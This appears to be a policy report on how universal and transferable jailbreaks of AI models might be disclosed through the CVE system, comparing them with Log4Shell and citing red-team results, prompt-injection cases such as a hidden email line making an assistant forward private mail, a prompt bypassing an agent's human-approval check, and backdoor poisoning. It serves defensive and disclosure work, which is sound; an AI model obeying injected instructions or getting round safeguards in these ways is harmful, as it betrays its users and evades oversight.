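# Disclosing AI weaknesses that affect many models: universal jailbreaks, the limits of CVE, and the alternatives

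## How software flaws are disclosed, and what a universal jailbreak is

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model to produce output its developer has tried to block. A universal jailbreak works for many kinds of forbidden request, and some jailbreaks also work on models from several developers. Whoever finds one has to decide whom to tell, in what order, and when to publish. People who find software flaws have faced the same decisions for decades. They usually follow coordinated disclosure, in which the finder first tells those who can fix the flaw, and the public learns of it after a fix or a deadline. Much of that practice relies on Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public list begun in 1999 that gives each accepted software vulnerability one identifier and a short record.

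No list of AI model weaknesses has comparable reach. Most proposals for such a list borrow from the software system, so it helps first to understand how that system handles an ordinary flaw.

### Log4Shell, from report to patch

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to write their logs. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit, and developers have built it into thousands of other software packages. In 2013 the project accepted a feature from an outside contributor that let Log4j look up data through a Java directory service. The feature did not check who controlled the directory. This flaw, which became famous as Log4Shell, allowed remote code execution, meaning that an attacker who could get chosen text into a log could make the machine load and run the attacker's code.

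The fullest account of what happened is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report from a panel the US government set up to study major cyber incidents. On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at Alibaba Cloud emailed Apache a description of the flaw, a pointer to the vulnerable code, a proof of concept and screenshots. Apache reserved an identifier, CVE-2021-44228, two days later. The CVE Program's public record, *Apache Log4j2 JNDI features do not protect against attacker controlled LDAP* (2021), gives the reservation date and credits Chen Zhaojun with finding the flaw.

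Apache could reserve the number itself because it is a CVE Numbering Authority (CNA), an organisation that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers within a stated scope. Many CNAs are suppliers that cover their own products, but the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) also lists researchers, national response teams, bug bounty companies and coordinators. The CNA whose scope fits best, often the supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier, provided the problem counts as a vulnerability under the program's rules.

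The next step is normally an embargo, an agreed period in which the finder and the supplier keep the flaw confidential while the supplier writes a fix. The CVE Program does not require one and leaves disclosure policy to its members. Apache judged an embargo impractical because so many people used Log4j. It worked on the fix in public from 29 November, added it to the source code on 5 December and tagged a release candidate the next day, without publishing an advisory. On 9 December the Alibaba engineer wrote again, because people on WeChat were discussing the flaw and a Chinese security company had posted a redacted screenshot of an exploit. The Cyber Safety Review Board thought it reasonable to suppose that someone had worked out the flaw from the release candidate, though it could not verify this. Apache brought the release forward and published version 2.15.0 on 10 December, together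 with the CVE record.

The finder in this case knew whom to contact. When a finder cannot reach the supplier, or when one flaw affects many suppliers, a coordinator can pass messages between them. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which now also takes reports about AI systems. CERT/CC played a small, late part in Log4Shell. It published a vulnerability note, which the CVE record links to, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) worked with the team behind VINCE, CERT/CC's coordination platform, on mitigations for makers of industrial control systems.

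The severity score came from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs on top of the CVE list. Its analysts gave Log4Shell 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS). A CVSS base score combines ratings of an attack's difficulty and its impact. The Log4Shell attack worked over the network, had low complexity, and required no account and no action by any user. A successful attack had a high impact on confidentiality, integrity and availability, and the damage could spread beyond the vulnerable component. A later Log4j flaw, CVE-2021-44832, has the same three impact ratings but scores only 6.6 on the Apache Software Foundation's security page. To exploit it, an attacker first needed write access to the logging configuration.

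### What defenders get from the identifier

An administrator who hears of a new flaw needs to know whether it affects their systems and what to install. In a one-paragraph notice on 10 December, *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), CISA gave the CVE number and the affected versions, 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1, and told users to upgrade to 2.15.0 or apply the recommended mitigations.

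The first fix was incomplete in some configurations. By the end of December, researchers had reported further problems and Apache had assigned four more identifiers. In its entry for Log4Shell, Apache now advises users to upgrade to version 2.17.0, or to 2.12.3 or 2.3.1 if they run older versions of Java. Log4Shell's identifier has stayed the same, so anyone who looks up CVE-2021-44228 today finds the corrected advice.

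*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) lists three things that a full NVD entry adds to a CVE: standard names for the affected products, a category for the underlying weakness, and a CVSS score. The product names let an organisation check quickly whether it runs an affected product. Software does much of this checking, since security scanners take in CVE data automatically (IT Pro, *CISA's CVE program shake-up*, 2026). The change history of NIST's NVD entry, *CVE-2021-44228*, shows that products from Cisco, Siemens, Intel and Apple were added over the following months. They all share one identifier because the CVE Program forbids a CNA to assign a second number to products that are vulnerable through the same shared code.

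The Log4j flaw had a cooperative finder, a responsive maintainer and an identifiable piece of code, but vulnerable copies were still hard to find. Log4j often sat several levels down inside other products, where common scanning methods missed it, and nobody had a list of who used it. CISA published a catalogue of vulnerable products on GitHub, and CISA and others wrote tools to find the library. One US cabinet department spent 33,000 hours on the response. The Cyber Safety Review Board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for perhaps a decade or longer.

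The database behind the process, the NVD, is also short of capacity. CVE submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025, according to a NIST announcement quoted by The Hacker News (2026). SC Media's *CISA publishes framework for improving CVE program as vulnerability counts rise* (2026) reports more than 67,000 new CVEs in 2026 by 18 September and names AI models that find vulnerabilities as one cause. Since 15 April 2026, NIST has listed every CVE but given priority for "enrichment" to those that meet certain criteria. Enrichment adds severity scores and product data, as MeriTalk's *NIST Changing CVE Enrichment for Vulnerability Database* explains. Log4Shell would still qualify for priority, because CISA added it to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on the day it was published. Many lesser flaws will now have a number and a description but no NVD analysis. Any plan to report large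 numbers of AI weaknesses through the same channel has to account for this limited capacity.

### The layers of a deployed model

Log4j comes as a file with a version number, whereas an AI model in use is made up of parts that change at different speeds and may belong to different companies.

Suppose someone types a question into a chat site or a coding tool. The application places the question after a system prompt, a set of standing instructions about the model's role and limits that the user normally does not see. Classifiers, separate models trained to recognise dangerous content, may check the input. The main model then computes an answer from its weights, the numbers set by training. The weights also contain any tendency to refuse that the developer has trained into the model. More classifiers can check the answer before the user sees it, or monitor the model's internal activations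 while it works. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, describes how developers added these classifiers over time, so that a harmful request had to get past several systems instead of one.

The system prompt is only text, so whoever runs the application can rewrite it in minutes. Developers can also change classifiers fairly quickly, without changing the main model, by lowering the threshold for blocking or retraining them on examples of a new attack. The drawback is false alarms. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the safeguards to be cautious and accepted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. The developer of a hosted model can also take the blunter step of restricting access to users with verified identities or switching the model off.

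Changing the weights takes longer. Cattell and colleagues point out that a software flaw usually has a clear fix, but a problem in a model may require retraining, a different architecture or a new definition of the model's purpose. A retrained model also needs testing again, because retraining may have changed its other behaviour. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so the developer cannot recall copies already downloaded, and a person who runs one can leave out the classifiers.

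The application often belongs to another company. People can use Claude through Anthropic's website, its programming interface, or products such as the coding tool Cursor. In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose a common AI reporting form. Developers who spoke to them stressed that people can reach one model in many ways. To fix a flaw, developers need to know the model, the version, the access channel and the user's location.

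A developer in a hurry will therefore tend to respond to a jailbreak by changing a classifier, which may stop the attack but leave the weakness in the model's weights. Users of a hosted model install nothing, so they may never learn about the change. Cattell and colleagues observe that end users of such services cannot readily see which version they are using, and that nobody can reproduce the problem once the developer has fixed it. The same jailbreak might soon fail on the developer's own site but still work through a partner's product that runs without the new classifier.

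### Universal and transferable jailbreaks

CNAS calls a jailbreak universal if the same added text gets a model to give prohibited answers to many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Its example is "Do Anything Now", a text that circulated soon after ChatGPT's launch and that users could attach to almost any question, whether about hacking, weapons or sexual content, to get an answer. A non-universal jailbreak works for one request or a few. There are degrees between the two, and CNAS's proposed severity rating distinguishes jailbreaks that work for a single prompt, for many prompts in one domain, and for many prompts across several domains.

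Developers and government testers look for universal jailbreaks because an attacker who has one can reuse it for any request. CNAS reports that in January 2026 Anthropic's defences withstood more than 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts without a universal jailbreak, though testers still found non-universal ones. In February the UK AI Security Institute developed a stronger automated attack method, and in April it found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The January result is progress, but it shows only that the defences held against the attacks in use at the time.

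Neither test shows whether a jailbreak for one company's model would work on another's. That is a separate property called transferability. Longpre and colleagues use "universal flaws" to mean flaws that can affect many AI systems at once, which is transferability, while CNAS and developers use "universal" to mean that a jailbreak works on a wide range of requests, though perhaps on only a single model. Someone reading both can easily mistake a finding about one property for a finding about the other.

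The two properties combine in four ways. The cases in this table are invented.

| | Works on one model | Works on models from several developers |
|---|---|---|
| **Works for one request or a few** | An odd wording of a single question about picking locks gets an answer from one version of one chatbot. The next version refuses it. | One question about one restricted chemical gets an answer from four companies' models, because none of their safeguards recognises the wording. Questions about other chemicals fail. |
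| **Works for many requests** | A fixed block of text unlocks questions about malware, fraud and weapons on one company's model, thanks to a quirk in that company's classifier. | The same kind of text, with little or no change, unlocks all those subjects on models from five companies. |

The lock-picking case calls for an ordinary bug report to one company. The classifier quirk is far more serious, but one company can still receive the report and deal with it. The chemical question has to be reported to several companies, but the stakes are limited unless the chemical is very dangerous. The software process helps least with the last case. Every affected developer needs to know, but the finder may not be able to identify them all, and a fix at one company doesn't protect customers of the others. Those customers may even be worse off if a public fix reveals the method.

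A finder who has tried a jailbreak on only one model does not know whether it works on others. Testing this requires access to other developers' systems and some care, since each attempt records the method in another company's logs.

According to CNAS, jailbreaks exist because a model learns only an approximate boundary between what to answer and what to refuse. No model generalises perfectly from its training data, so some requests will always fall on the wrong side. It is harder to explain why the same text works on models built by different companies, since those models must also make the same mistake. They probably do so because developers train similar architectures on overlapping data and teach refusal in similar ways. Such a weakness belongs to a class of models rather than to one product. Log4Shell affected Cisco's and Apple's products because they contained the same library, and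 the repair was to replace it. By contrast, two models open to the same jailbreak may have no component in common, and each developer has to find its own remedy.

### Prompt injection, flaws and incidents

People often confuse jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data that an AI application reads, and the instructions make it act against its user or operator. For example, a stranger might send an email with a hidden line telling the recipient's AI assistant to forward private correspondence. If the assistant complies while summarising the recipient's email, the recipient is the victim and asked for nothing improper. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get output that the developer's rules forbid. The two can occur together, when the hidden text contains a jailbreak that gets the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The email case fits more easily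 into a system built for software because it looks much more like a conventional security breach, in which an outsider gains access to someone else's data.

AI reporting proposals use the word "flaw" to cover both, along with problems such as bias that arise without an attack, but they define it differently. Cattell and colleagues defined it in 2024 as unexpected model behaviour outside the defined intent and scope of the model's design. Longpre and colleagues later defined it as conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects of using the system. The later definition suits jailbreaks better, because developers have expected jailbreaks for years, which makes "unexpected" an awkward test. It is easier to determine whether a policy forbids the output, at least where the developer has published one.

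A flaw can exist without hurting anyone, whereas Longpre and colleagues define an incident as a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or policy violations. A tester who uses a jailbreak to get a model to explain something dangerous, and reports it, has found a flaw. If a criminal uses the same jailbreak to write ransomware and locks a clinic out of its records, that is an incident. Including "policy violations" makes the distinction less clear, since any successful jailbreak violates a policy. CNAS adds to the confusion by calling the discovery of a jailbreak a "jailbreak incident".

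Governments and developers may act on a flaw before it is known to have harmed anyone, as they did with Claude Fable 5. Within days of its release, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken the model and had apparently extracted information useful for cyberattacks. Anthropic called the finding "a potential narrow, non-universal jailbreak". The Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from the model, and Anthropic responded by cutting off public access entirely. CNAS's account of the episode describes no resulting attack. Under the stricter definition of "incident", which requires that somebody was harmed, the order and the shutdown were responses to a flaw rather than an incident, and the two sides still disagreed about how serious that flaw was.

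## What the CVE Program accepts from AI systems

To get a CVE identifier for a flaw in an AI system, a finder has to persuade a CNA that the flaw is a vulnerability. AI products contain plenty of conventional software, whose bugs qualify easily. Whether a jailbreak qualifies depends on how a CNA interprets a few lines of the program's rules, and the model's developer is often the first CNA to decide.

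### The definition and the eligibility rules

The CVE Program's current rules, version 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. They define a vulnerability in two parts joined by a semicolon. The first covers "one or more weaknesses in a Product that can be exploited", with a negative impact on confidentiality, integrity or availability. The second covers conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". The rules do not explain whether a flaw must satisfy both parts. Most software bugs do, so this hardly matters for them. But a jailbreak breaks a developer's policy and may expose nobody's data, so it might satisfy only the second part. Longpre and colleagues modelled their broader definition of an AI flaw closely on that part.

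The CNA rules recommend but do not require that a CNA assign an identifier when it has reasonable evidence of a vulnerability that is within its scope and is, or soon will be, public. Under the rules, CNAs must not treat the type of technology as "the sole basis for determining assignment", and the examples given include cloud services, artificial intelligence and machine learning. The 2024 version already contained this principle, which CVE Board members discussed in *Expected Impact of the CNA Rules 4.0*, an episode of the program's podcast, We Speak CVE.

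A CNA therefore cannot reject a report merely because the product is a language model, though it can still do so if it sees no security impact. CVE records can also cover products that run only on the developer's own servers, for which the program has a special tag, "exclusively-hosted-service".

### Three cases under the rules

The easiest case is unsafe loading of a model file. Some model formats can carry executable code, as NVIDIA explains in *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. Someone who downloads and opens a doctored model may therefore run an attacker's program on their own computer. This is remote code execution, the same kind of harm as Log4Shell. The identifier belongs to the framework, the software library that loaded the file and ran the code. The doctored file would not normally get its own identifier, because CNAs must not count general-purpose malicious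 code as a vulnerability. A CNA may also decide that the framework's risky behaviour is not a vulnerability if it is a default setting that the maker has documented consistently and that users widely know about.

Prompt injection in an application can qualify too. Companies use GitLab to store code and track work in tickets called issues, some of which are private. A record in CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, describes a GitLab flaw that let an attacker extract the contents of a private issue through prompt injection. Although the flaw involves a language model, the harm is an ordinary breach of confidentiality. It affected versions from 16.0 until the fixes in 17.6.5, 17.7.4 and 17.8.2. CISA rated the technical impact as total and recorded no known exploitation. An administrator running 17.7.3 can see from this record that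 the installation is vulnerable and that an ordinary upgrade to 17.7.4 fixes it.

The GitLab record classifies the flaw as CWE-1427, "Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting". The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) is a companion list to CVE that names types of mistake instead of individual flaws. Max Rattray of the security company Praetorian submitted this type in June 2024, according to CIRCL's copy of the entry's history. The name implies that the application is at fault for not making outside text safe before passing it to the model. But the longer description in CIRCL's *CWE 1427* adds that the model often has no way to distinguish malicious instructions from legitimate ones. If no application can reliably clean its input, part of the problem lies in the model.

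Amazon assigned the same type of identifier in 2026 to a flaw in Strands Agents Tools, a library for AI agents. According to GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a crafted prompt could bypass human approval of the agent's actions and run code on the machine hosting the agent. Version 0.8.5 fixed the flaw. As in a jailbreak, a prompt could defeat a safeguard, but this safeguard was a check in installable code, and defeating it could give an attacker control of someone's computer.

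The third case is a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot. Suppose a user pastes in a block of text and gets instructions for writing malware, which the developer's policy forbids. The chatbot is a product and the weakness can be exploited, but the user has not read anyone else's data, altered a record or taken the service down. The finder could claim that the jailbreak harms the safeguard's integrity, but that stretches the usual meaning of "integrity". A better argument uses the second half of the definition, under which a violation of security policy is a security impact. A ban on helping with malware is arguably a security policy, though a ban on sexually explicit fiction probably isn't.

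Even then, under another rule, CNAs should not count the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect detection or exploit mitigation techniques" as a vulnerability. A malware scanner is one such technique, since nobody expects it to catch everything. Refusal training and classifiers are also imperfect, because they learn only an approximate boundary between what to allow and what to block. The rule gives two examples of exceptions, a technique that is "fundamentally ineffective" and a specific vulnerability in how someone implemented it. A classifier that stops checking when it receives a very long message would probably qualify under the second. A finder could argue that a universal jailbreak shows a safeguard to be fundamentally ineffective, because it defeats the safeguard for almost any request. The developer could reply that the safeguard still stops everyone who does not have the jailbreak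 text.

The rules also say that a CNA that cannot clearly decide after a good-faith effort should err on the side of assigning a CVE ID, so that people can identify and discuss what the program calls a "Vulnerability-like" issue. This rule does not apply when a developer acting as a CNA is sure that jailbreaks are not vulnerabilities.

### The AI Working Group's playbook

The CVE Program has tried to write clearer guidance. Its AI Working Group grew out of a few extra meetings in 2024, and that August the Board asked for a charter so that it could vote on the group (CVE Program, 2024). The group planned to review a first draft of an "AI Playbook" on 12 May 2025, along with a proposal to add AI tags to CVE records (CVE Program, 2025). The schedule then slipped, and that summer the first draft was expected on 7 July (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025).

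According to the CVE Program's minutes, the Board met on 1 October 2025 and discussed a draft for organisations that release AI-enabled products. The draft focused on prompt injection and bugs in loading model files. The group told the Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models rather than in the models themselves. The minutes do not mention jailbreaks.

Those present discussed whether to publish the playbook as a white paper or a blog post. They also wanted precise guidance on distinguishing vulnerabilities from weaknesses and exploits. In CVE terms, a weakness is a type of mistake, a vulnerability is an instance of that mistake in a particular product, and an exploit is a way to take advantage of the vulnerability. The text of a jailbreak looks most like an exploit. The finder can show that it works but often cannot identify the underlying mistake, so it is hard to decide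 what a CVE identifier would refer to. Those present also broadly supported a separate proposal to put case studies of different kinds of CVE on the program's website.

The program does not appear to have published a final version. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025), which cover a meeting held three weeks later, do not mention the playbook. By the end of October the Board was also dealing with a growing number of poor or unconfirmed vulnerability reports, some of them produced with AI. The CVE Program's minutes show that it referred this problem to the AI group as well. In July 2026 the program held a forum on AI, for which more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. The forum notes (CVE Program, 2026) deal almost entirely with AI tools that find bugs in software and do not mention the playbook either.

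### NVIDIA's case against CVEs for models

NVIDIA goes further than the working group, arguing that CVEs should go to frameworks and applications, and almost never to models. It sorts proposed model CVEs into three groups. Some describe bugs in the software around the model. Others describe supply-chain problems, such as tampered weights or a compromised repository, which NVIDIA would track with supply-chain security tools. The rest describe statistical behaviour that comes with machine learning, such as memorised training data, bias and susceptibility to adversarial prompts, including jailbreaks.

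NVIDIA supports the argument by comparing jailbreaks to SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a badly built web form. The database runs the commands correctly. The fault is in the application that passed them on, so the application gets the CVE. NVIDIA sees a jailbroken model as similar to the database, because the model has applied its parameters as trained and the application has failed to detect or limit hostile queries.

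From this NVIDIA derives two questions to ask before assigning a CVE to a model:

1. Has the model failed at its intended inference function in a way that violates a security property?
2. Is the problem unique to this model, so that an identifier would help users find and fix it, instead of restating an attack that works on all models?

NVIDIA answers no to both in nearly every case. It makes an exception for deliberate poisoning, in which an attacker adds malicious samples to the training data to give the model a backdoor. For example, an image classifier might mislabel any picture that contains a hidden trigger. The poisoned weights are a specific file that people can identify and stop using, so NVIDIA accepts that they may deserve a CVE, though it thinks checks on where data and models come from often work better. The CVE rules allow for this exception because they let CNAs treat a maliciously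 modified product as a vulnerability, and they list backdoors as an example.

NVIDIA would still bear some responsibility under this argument, because it makes some of the software that would receive the identifiers. The security company Zafran notes in *No CVE, No Problem* that bugs in NVIDIA's Triton Inference Server have had standard CVE entries and patches.

### When the developer has promised a safeguard

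NVIDIA's claim that a jailbroken model is working as designed can mean two things. One is that the model computes its output from its weights in the normal way, which is true, but nearly every vulnerable program also runs as written. Log4j's lookup feature did what its contributor built it to do, and Log4Shell still got a CVE. CNAs should also count insecure default settings as vulnerabilities, even though a product with them works as its maker configured it.

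"As designed" may instead refer to what the developer intended. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for malware and tells customers that it will refuse them, a jailbreak that gets an answer has made the model fail at something the developer designed it to do. The database comparison doesn't apply to this reading, because nobody sells a database on the promise that it will recognise and refuse malicious commands.

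So if the developer has promised a safeguard, the answer to the first part of NVIDIA's first question should be yes. That leaves the question of whether the failure violates a security property. NVIDIA summarises CVE policy as requiring a violation of confidentiality, integrity or availability, but this omits the half of the definition about security policy. Under the full definition, a jailbreak that defeats a promised safeguard against malware or intrusion could reasonably count as a vulnerability.

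In other parts of the rules, a supplier's claims can decide whether an issue counts as a vulnerability. CNAs should not normally treat a physical attack on a device as a vulnerability unless the product has a security feature, supported claim or policy that defends against that attack. Similarly, the CVE Program's 2024 rules did not count bypassing detection as a vulnerability unless, for example, the product explicitly claimed to detect a specific pattern but failed to. A finder could have cited that exception against a developer that had promised to block a named kind of request.

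The August 2026 revision removed this example and replaced it with the two about ineffective techniques and faulty implementations. The CVE Program describes the change as a clarification, but it has a practical effect on jailbreak reports. A finder now has to argue that the safeguard itself is inadequate, and can't rely only on the developer's promise. Because the exceptions are still only examples, a finder can still argue from a broken promise, but the argument is weaker than it was in July. The old wording also had a drawback, since a developer could reduce its exposure to CVEs by promising less.

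NVIDIA's second question is a stronger objection to CVEs for jailbreaks. Users of a hosted model have no patch to install, so they can do little with an identifier. But the question also excludes flaws for being widespread, which is hard to defend. A jailbreak that works on five companies' models isn't unique to any of them, and those companies need a common name for it more than a single company would. Under the rules, CNAs should also assign identifiers whether or not a fix exists.

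Open-weight models are the hardest case for NVIDIA's position. A jailbreak might work reliably on one version of a downloadable model and fail on the next. The vulnerable weights would then be a particular file, just as poisoned weights are, and a company running that file could respond to a warning by upgrading or adding a classifier. An attacker created the backdoor in the poisoned weights, whereas the weakness to jailbreaks arose by accident, as most software vulnerabilities do.

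### OpenAI's exclusions

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products, so it makes the initial decision on whether a flaw in them gets a CVE identifier. Its policy on assigning identifiers, published on 20 November 2025, covers technical flaws that could reasonably compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, data or distributed software (OpenAI, 2025). The policy excludes "AI model safety vulnerabilities", including jailbreaks, hallucinations and policy bypasses, and directs people to report them through separate channels.

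A second exclusion depends on where the software runs. OpenAI generally assigns CVE identifiers for flaws in software it distributes, including flaws that users must act to fix, but generally does not reserve them for server-side issues. It also excludes misconfigurations, informational findings and fixes that only add a layer of defence.

The jailbreak exclusion probably complies with the rule against judging by type of technology, because OpenAI bases it on the kind of harm and not on the presence of AI. The server-side exclusion is closer to breaking the rule, since cloud services are among the technologies the rule names. However, OpenAI's "generally" leaves room for exceptions. OpenAI could also point out that the rules recommend disclosure and assignment mainly when a flaw could cause significant harm or when other parties need to act, and customers rarely need to act on a server-side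 fix.

The second exclusion matters even for flaws that plainly qualify. Zafran cites seven ChatGPT flaws that attackers might have used to leak personal data as examples of prompt-injection flaws that typically receive no CVE. Zafran says this is because such flaws are a matter of system behaviour, with no discrete defect to patch. But the GitLab flaw, which was also a prompt injection that leaked private information, has a CVE record. GitLab's customers could install a new version, whereas ChatGPT's users depend on OpenAI to change the service. This difference may explain the outcomes better than anything about the models.

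OpenAI's refusal need not be final. If a flaw is already public and the responsible CNA has announced in advance that it will not assign an identifier, a Root (an organisation that supervises a group of CNAs) must decide whether a vulnerability exists. If it decides that one does, it must have another CNA assign the identifier within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. OpenAI's policy arguably counts as such an announcement for jailbreaks. A finder who has kept the jailbreak private must open a dispute instead. Review is therefore more automatic for finders who publish a jailbreak than for those who report it privately, which is a poor incentive when the method is dangerous.

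### AI companies as finders of software bugs

CISA, which sponsors the CVE Program, wants AI companies to take a larger part in it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026). One result is a six-month trial, described in the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*. The trial would let leading AI companies, as researchers, assign identifiers to the large numbers of software bugs they may find with their models. It would not extend CVE to the AI models themselves.

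The pilot's conditions make sense only for software. A participating company must have humans validate its findings, supply reproducible evidence, identify the product by its repository or download, and give the affected versions as precisely as it can. If the product's supplier is a CNA, the company may not assign an identifier. Otherwise, it must notify the supplier and wait 72 hours to see whether another CNA assigns one. The pilot has no provisions for jailbreaks or other weaknesses in participants' own models, so a company could assign identifiers to bugs in other people's code while continuing to exclude jailbreaks of its own chatbot.

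### The AI flaws already in the list

Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, measured how much of the CVE list relates to AI. He built a system of AI agents in which one part proposes a classification and another criticises it. The system sorted about 128,000 CVEs from 2021 to 2025 into three classes: unrelated to AI, traditional vulnerabilities in the AI supply chain, and adversarial AI. It then matched the adversarial cases to NIST's 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

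About 1.57% of the records, or roughly 2,000, were relevant to AI. Supply-chain flaws made up 1.05% of all records (about 1,340) and adversarial flaws 0.52% (about 670). Unlike NVIDIA, Maugeri uses "supply chain" to cover conventional bugs in the software used to build and run AI. Records with adversarial implications became more common from 2024, though some categories in the NIST taxonomy still had few records.

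Maugeri could count only flaws that somebody had reported and a CNA had accepted, so his finding of two conventional bugs for every adversarial flaw gives only limited support to the working group's view that most problems arise in applications. If developers exclude jailbreaks, few will appear in the list, however common they are in practice. The classification also relied on AI agents reading CVE records, which are often short, and Maugeri recommends using full advisories and other outside sources in future work.

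### Arguments for extending CVE

The rules allow the program to accept new kinds of vulnerability. "Sociotechnical and other changes over time" may turn something acceptable into a vulnerability, and the CVE Program gives two precedents. Faster computers made older cryptographic algorithms insecure, and attitudes changed towards protocols that send data unencrypted, although the products themselves stayed the same. Jailbreaks could be described similarly, since an answer that was merely embarrassing from a less capable model may be a security problem from one that can give competent help with an intrusion. If a consensus forms around such an issue, the program must consider changing its rules.

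Two developers could also use a CVE identifier to establish that they are discussing the same jailbreak technique, even if neither has a patch. At the July 2026 forum, Jerry Gamblin of Empirical Security described CVE as a system for solving a naming problem, according to the CVE Program's notes. He was arguing that people should not panic about the growing number of records, but the same idea supports including jailbreaks.

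The main problem is the volume of submissions, which participants at the forum reported had risen tenfold or more in some places. They also reported duplicates, backlogs and burnout. Jailbreaks could make this much worse, because a finder can reword one in minutes and CNAs would have to decide whether each variant was new. Participants did not clearly agree on how far to change the program.

A limited extension would avoid much of this burden, and the rules already contain a suitable test. Under the rules, CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign it an identifier if it could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the supplier needs to act or assess the risk. Requiring jailbreaks to meet both conditions would exclude those that only get a chatbot to explain how to pick a lock, along with most flaws that a developer can fix alone on its own servers. A universal jailbreak for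 a capable open-weight model would still qualify, because every company running a copy has to protect that copy itself.

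## Where a CVE record fails to describe a jailbreak

Suppose a finder has a block of text that gets models from three companies to answer many forbidden questions about hacking. A CNA agrees that this jailbreak is a vulnerability and starts to write its CVE record. Developers A and B run their models on their own servers, while Developer C publishes its model's weights. The finder has tried the text ten times on each of these models, and ten times on a model from Developer D, which refused every time.

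Under the CVE Program's 2024 rules, a record must name at least one product that is or might be affected and give the vulnerability type, a description and a public reference. It should also identify the fixed versions. This table compares a first draft of a record for the jailbreak with what administrators could learn about Log4Shell.

| | Log4Shell | The invented jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Product** | Log4j | Models A, B and C; model D unknown |
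| **Affected versions** | 2.0-beta9 to 2.14.1 | Models A and B as they ran on the day of the test; the first release of model C and an unknown number of modified copies |
| **Description** | A lookup feature does not check who controls the directory it contacts | A text gets answers to many forbidden questions about hacking |
| **Evidence** | A proof of concept runs the attacker's code | 7 successes in 10 attempts on A, 4 on B, 9 on C, 0 on D |
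| **Fixed version** | 2.15.0, later 2.17.0 | A has changed a classifier; B has not replied; C promises a fix in its next release |

A CVE description should contain enough information to distinguish the vulnerability from similar ones, but the draft description would fit thousands of jailbreaks. Apache could name the faulty feature in Log4j without publishing an attack. Jailbreaks often differ only in their text or technique, so a precise description may be enough for a reader to reproduce one.

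### Which products to list

The finder of a jailbreak can list only the models that somebody has tested it on, because there is no shared library to look for, as there was with Log4j. Whether the list is likely to be complete depends on how often a jailbreak that works on one developer's model also works on another's.

The best-known early evidence that jailbreaks transfer between models comes from a 2023 paper by Andy Zou and colleagues, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. They searched for attack text using open-weight models, whose internal workings they could inspect. The text they found also got forbidden answers from commercial chatbots made by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The result shows that attacks can transfer, but not how often they do now, because developers have since replaced all those models and added new defences.

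FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit in Berkeley, ran a much more recent test in July 2026. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) ran one set of attacks against the flagship models of four developers. They combined 67 techniques, mostly from public sources, into 1,500 attacks. A program chose 1,000 of the combinations at random, and an experienced red-teamer (someone who attacks a system to find its weaknesses) chose the other 500. The requests covered five areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. An attack counted as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 requests in at least one area.

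| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | over $14,000, if one exists |

The costs apply to an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), warns that the costs measure how hard a jailbreak is to find and are not market prices.

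These counts are direct evidence that attacks can transfer between models. The red-teamer did not tailor the 500 expert attacks to any one model. Since 385 of them were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, at least 116 were universal on both (385 + 231 − 500), though not necessarily in the same area. But none of the 500 was universal on the other two models. So in the invented record, success on A, B and C justifies testing D but is weak evidence for listing it as affected.

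The team also measured the effect of individual techniques. Some raised the success rate on both vulnerable models in every area, while others helped in some cases and hurt or did nothing in others. Timm and colleagues mostly rewrote published attacks instead of copying them, because developers block the exact text of attacks that circulate widely. In their view, an attack's underlying mechanism transfers between models even though its wording often doesn't. If a finder pastes the same text into a fourth model and gets a refusal, that may show only that the fourth developer has seen the text.

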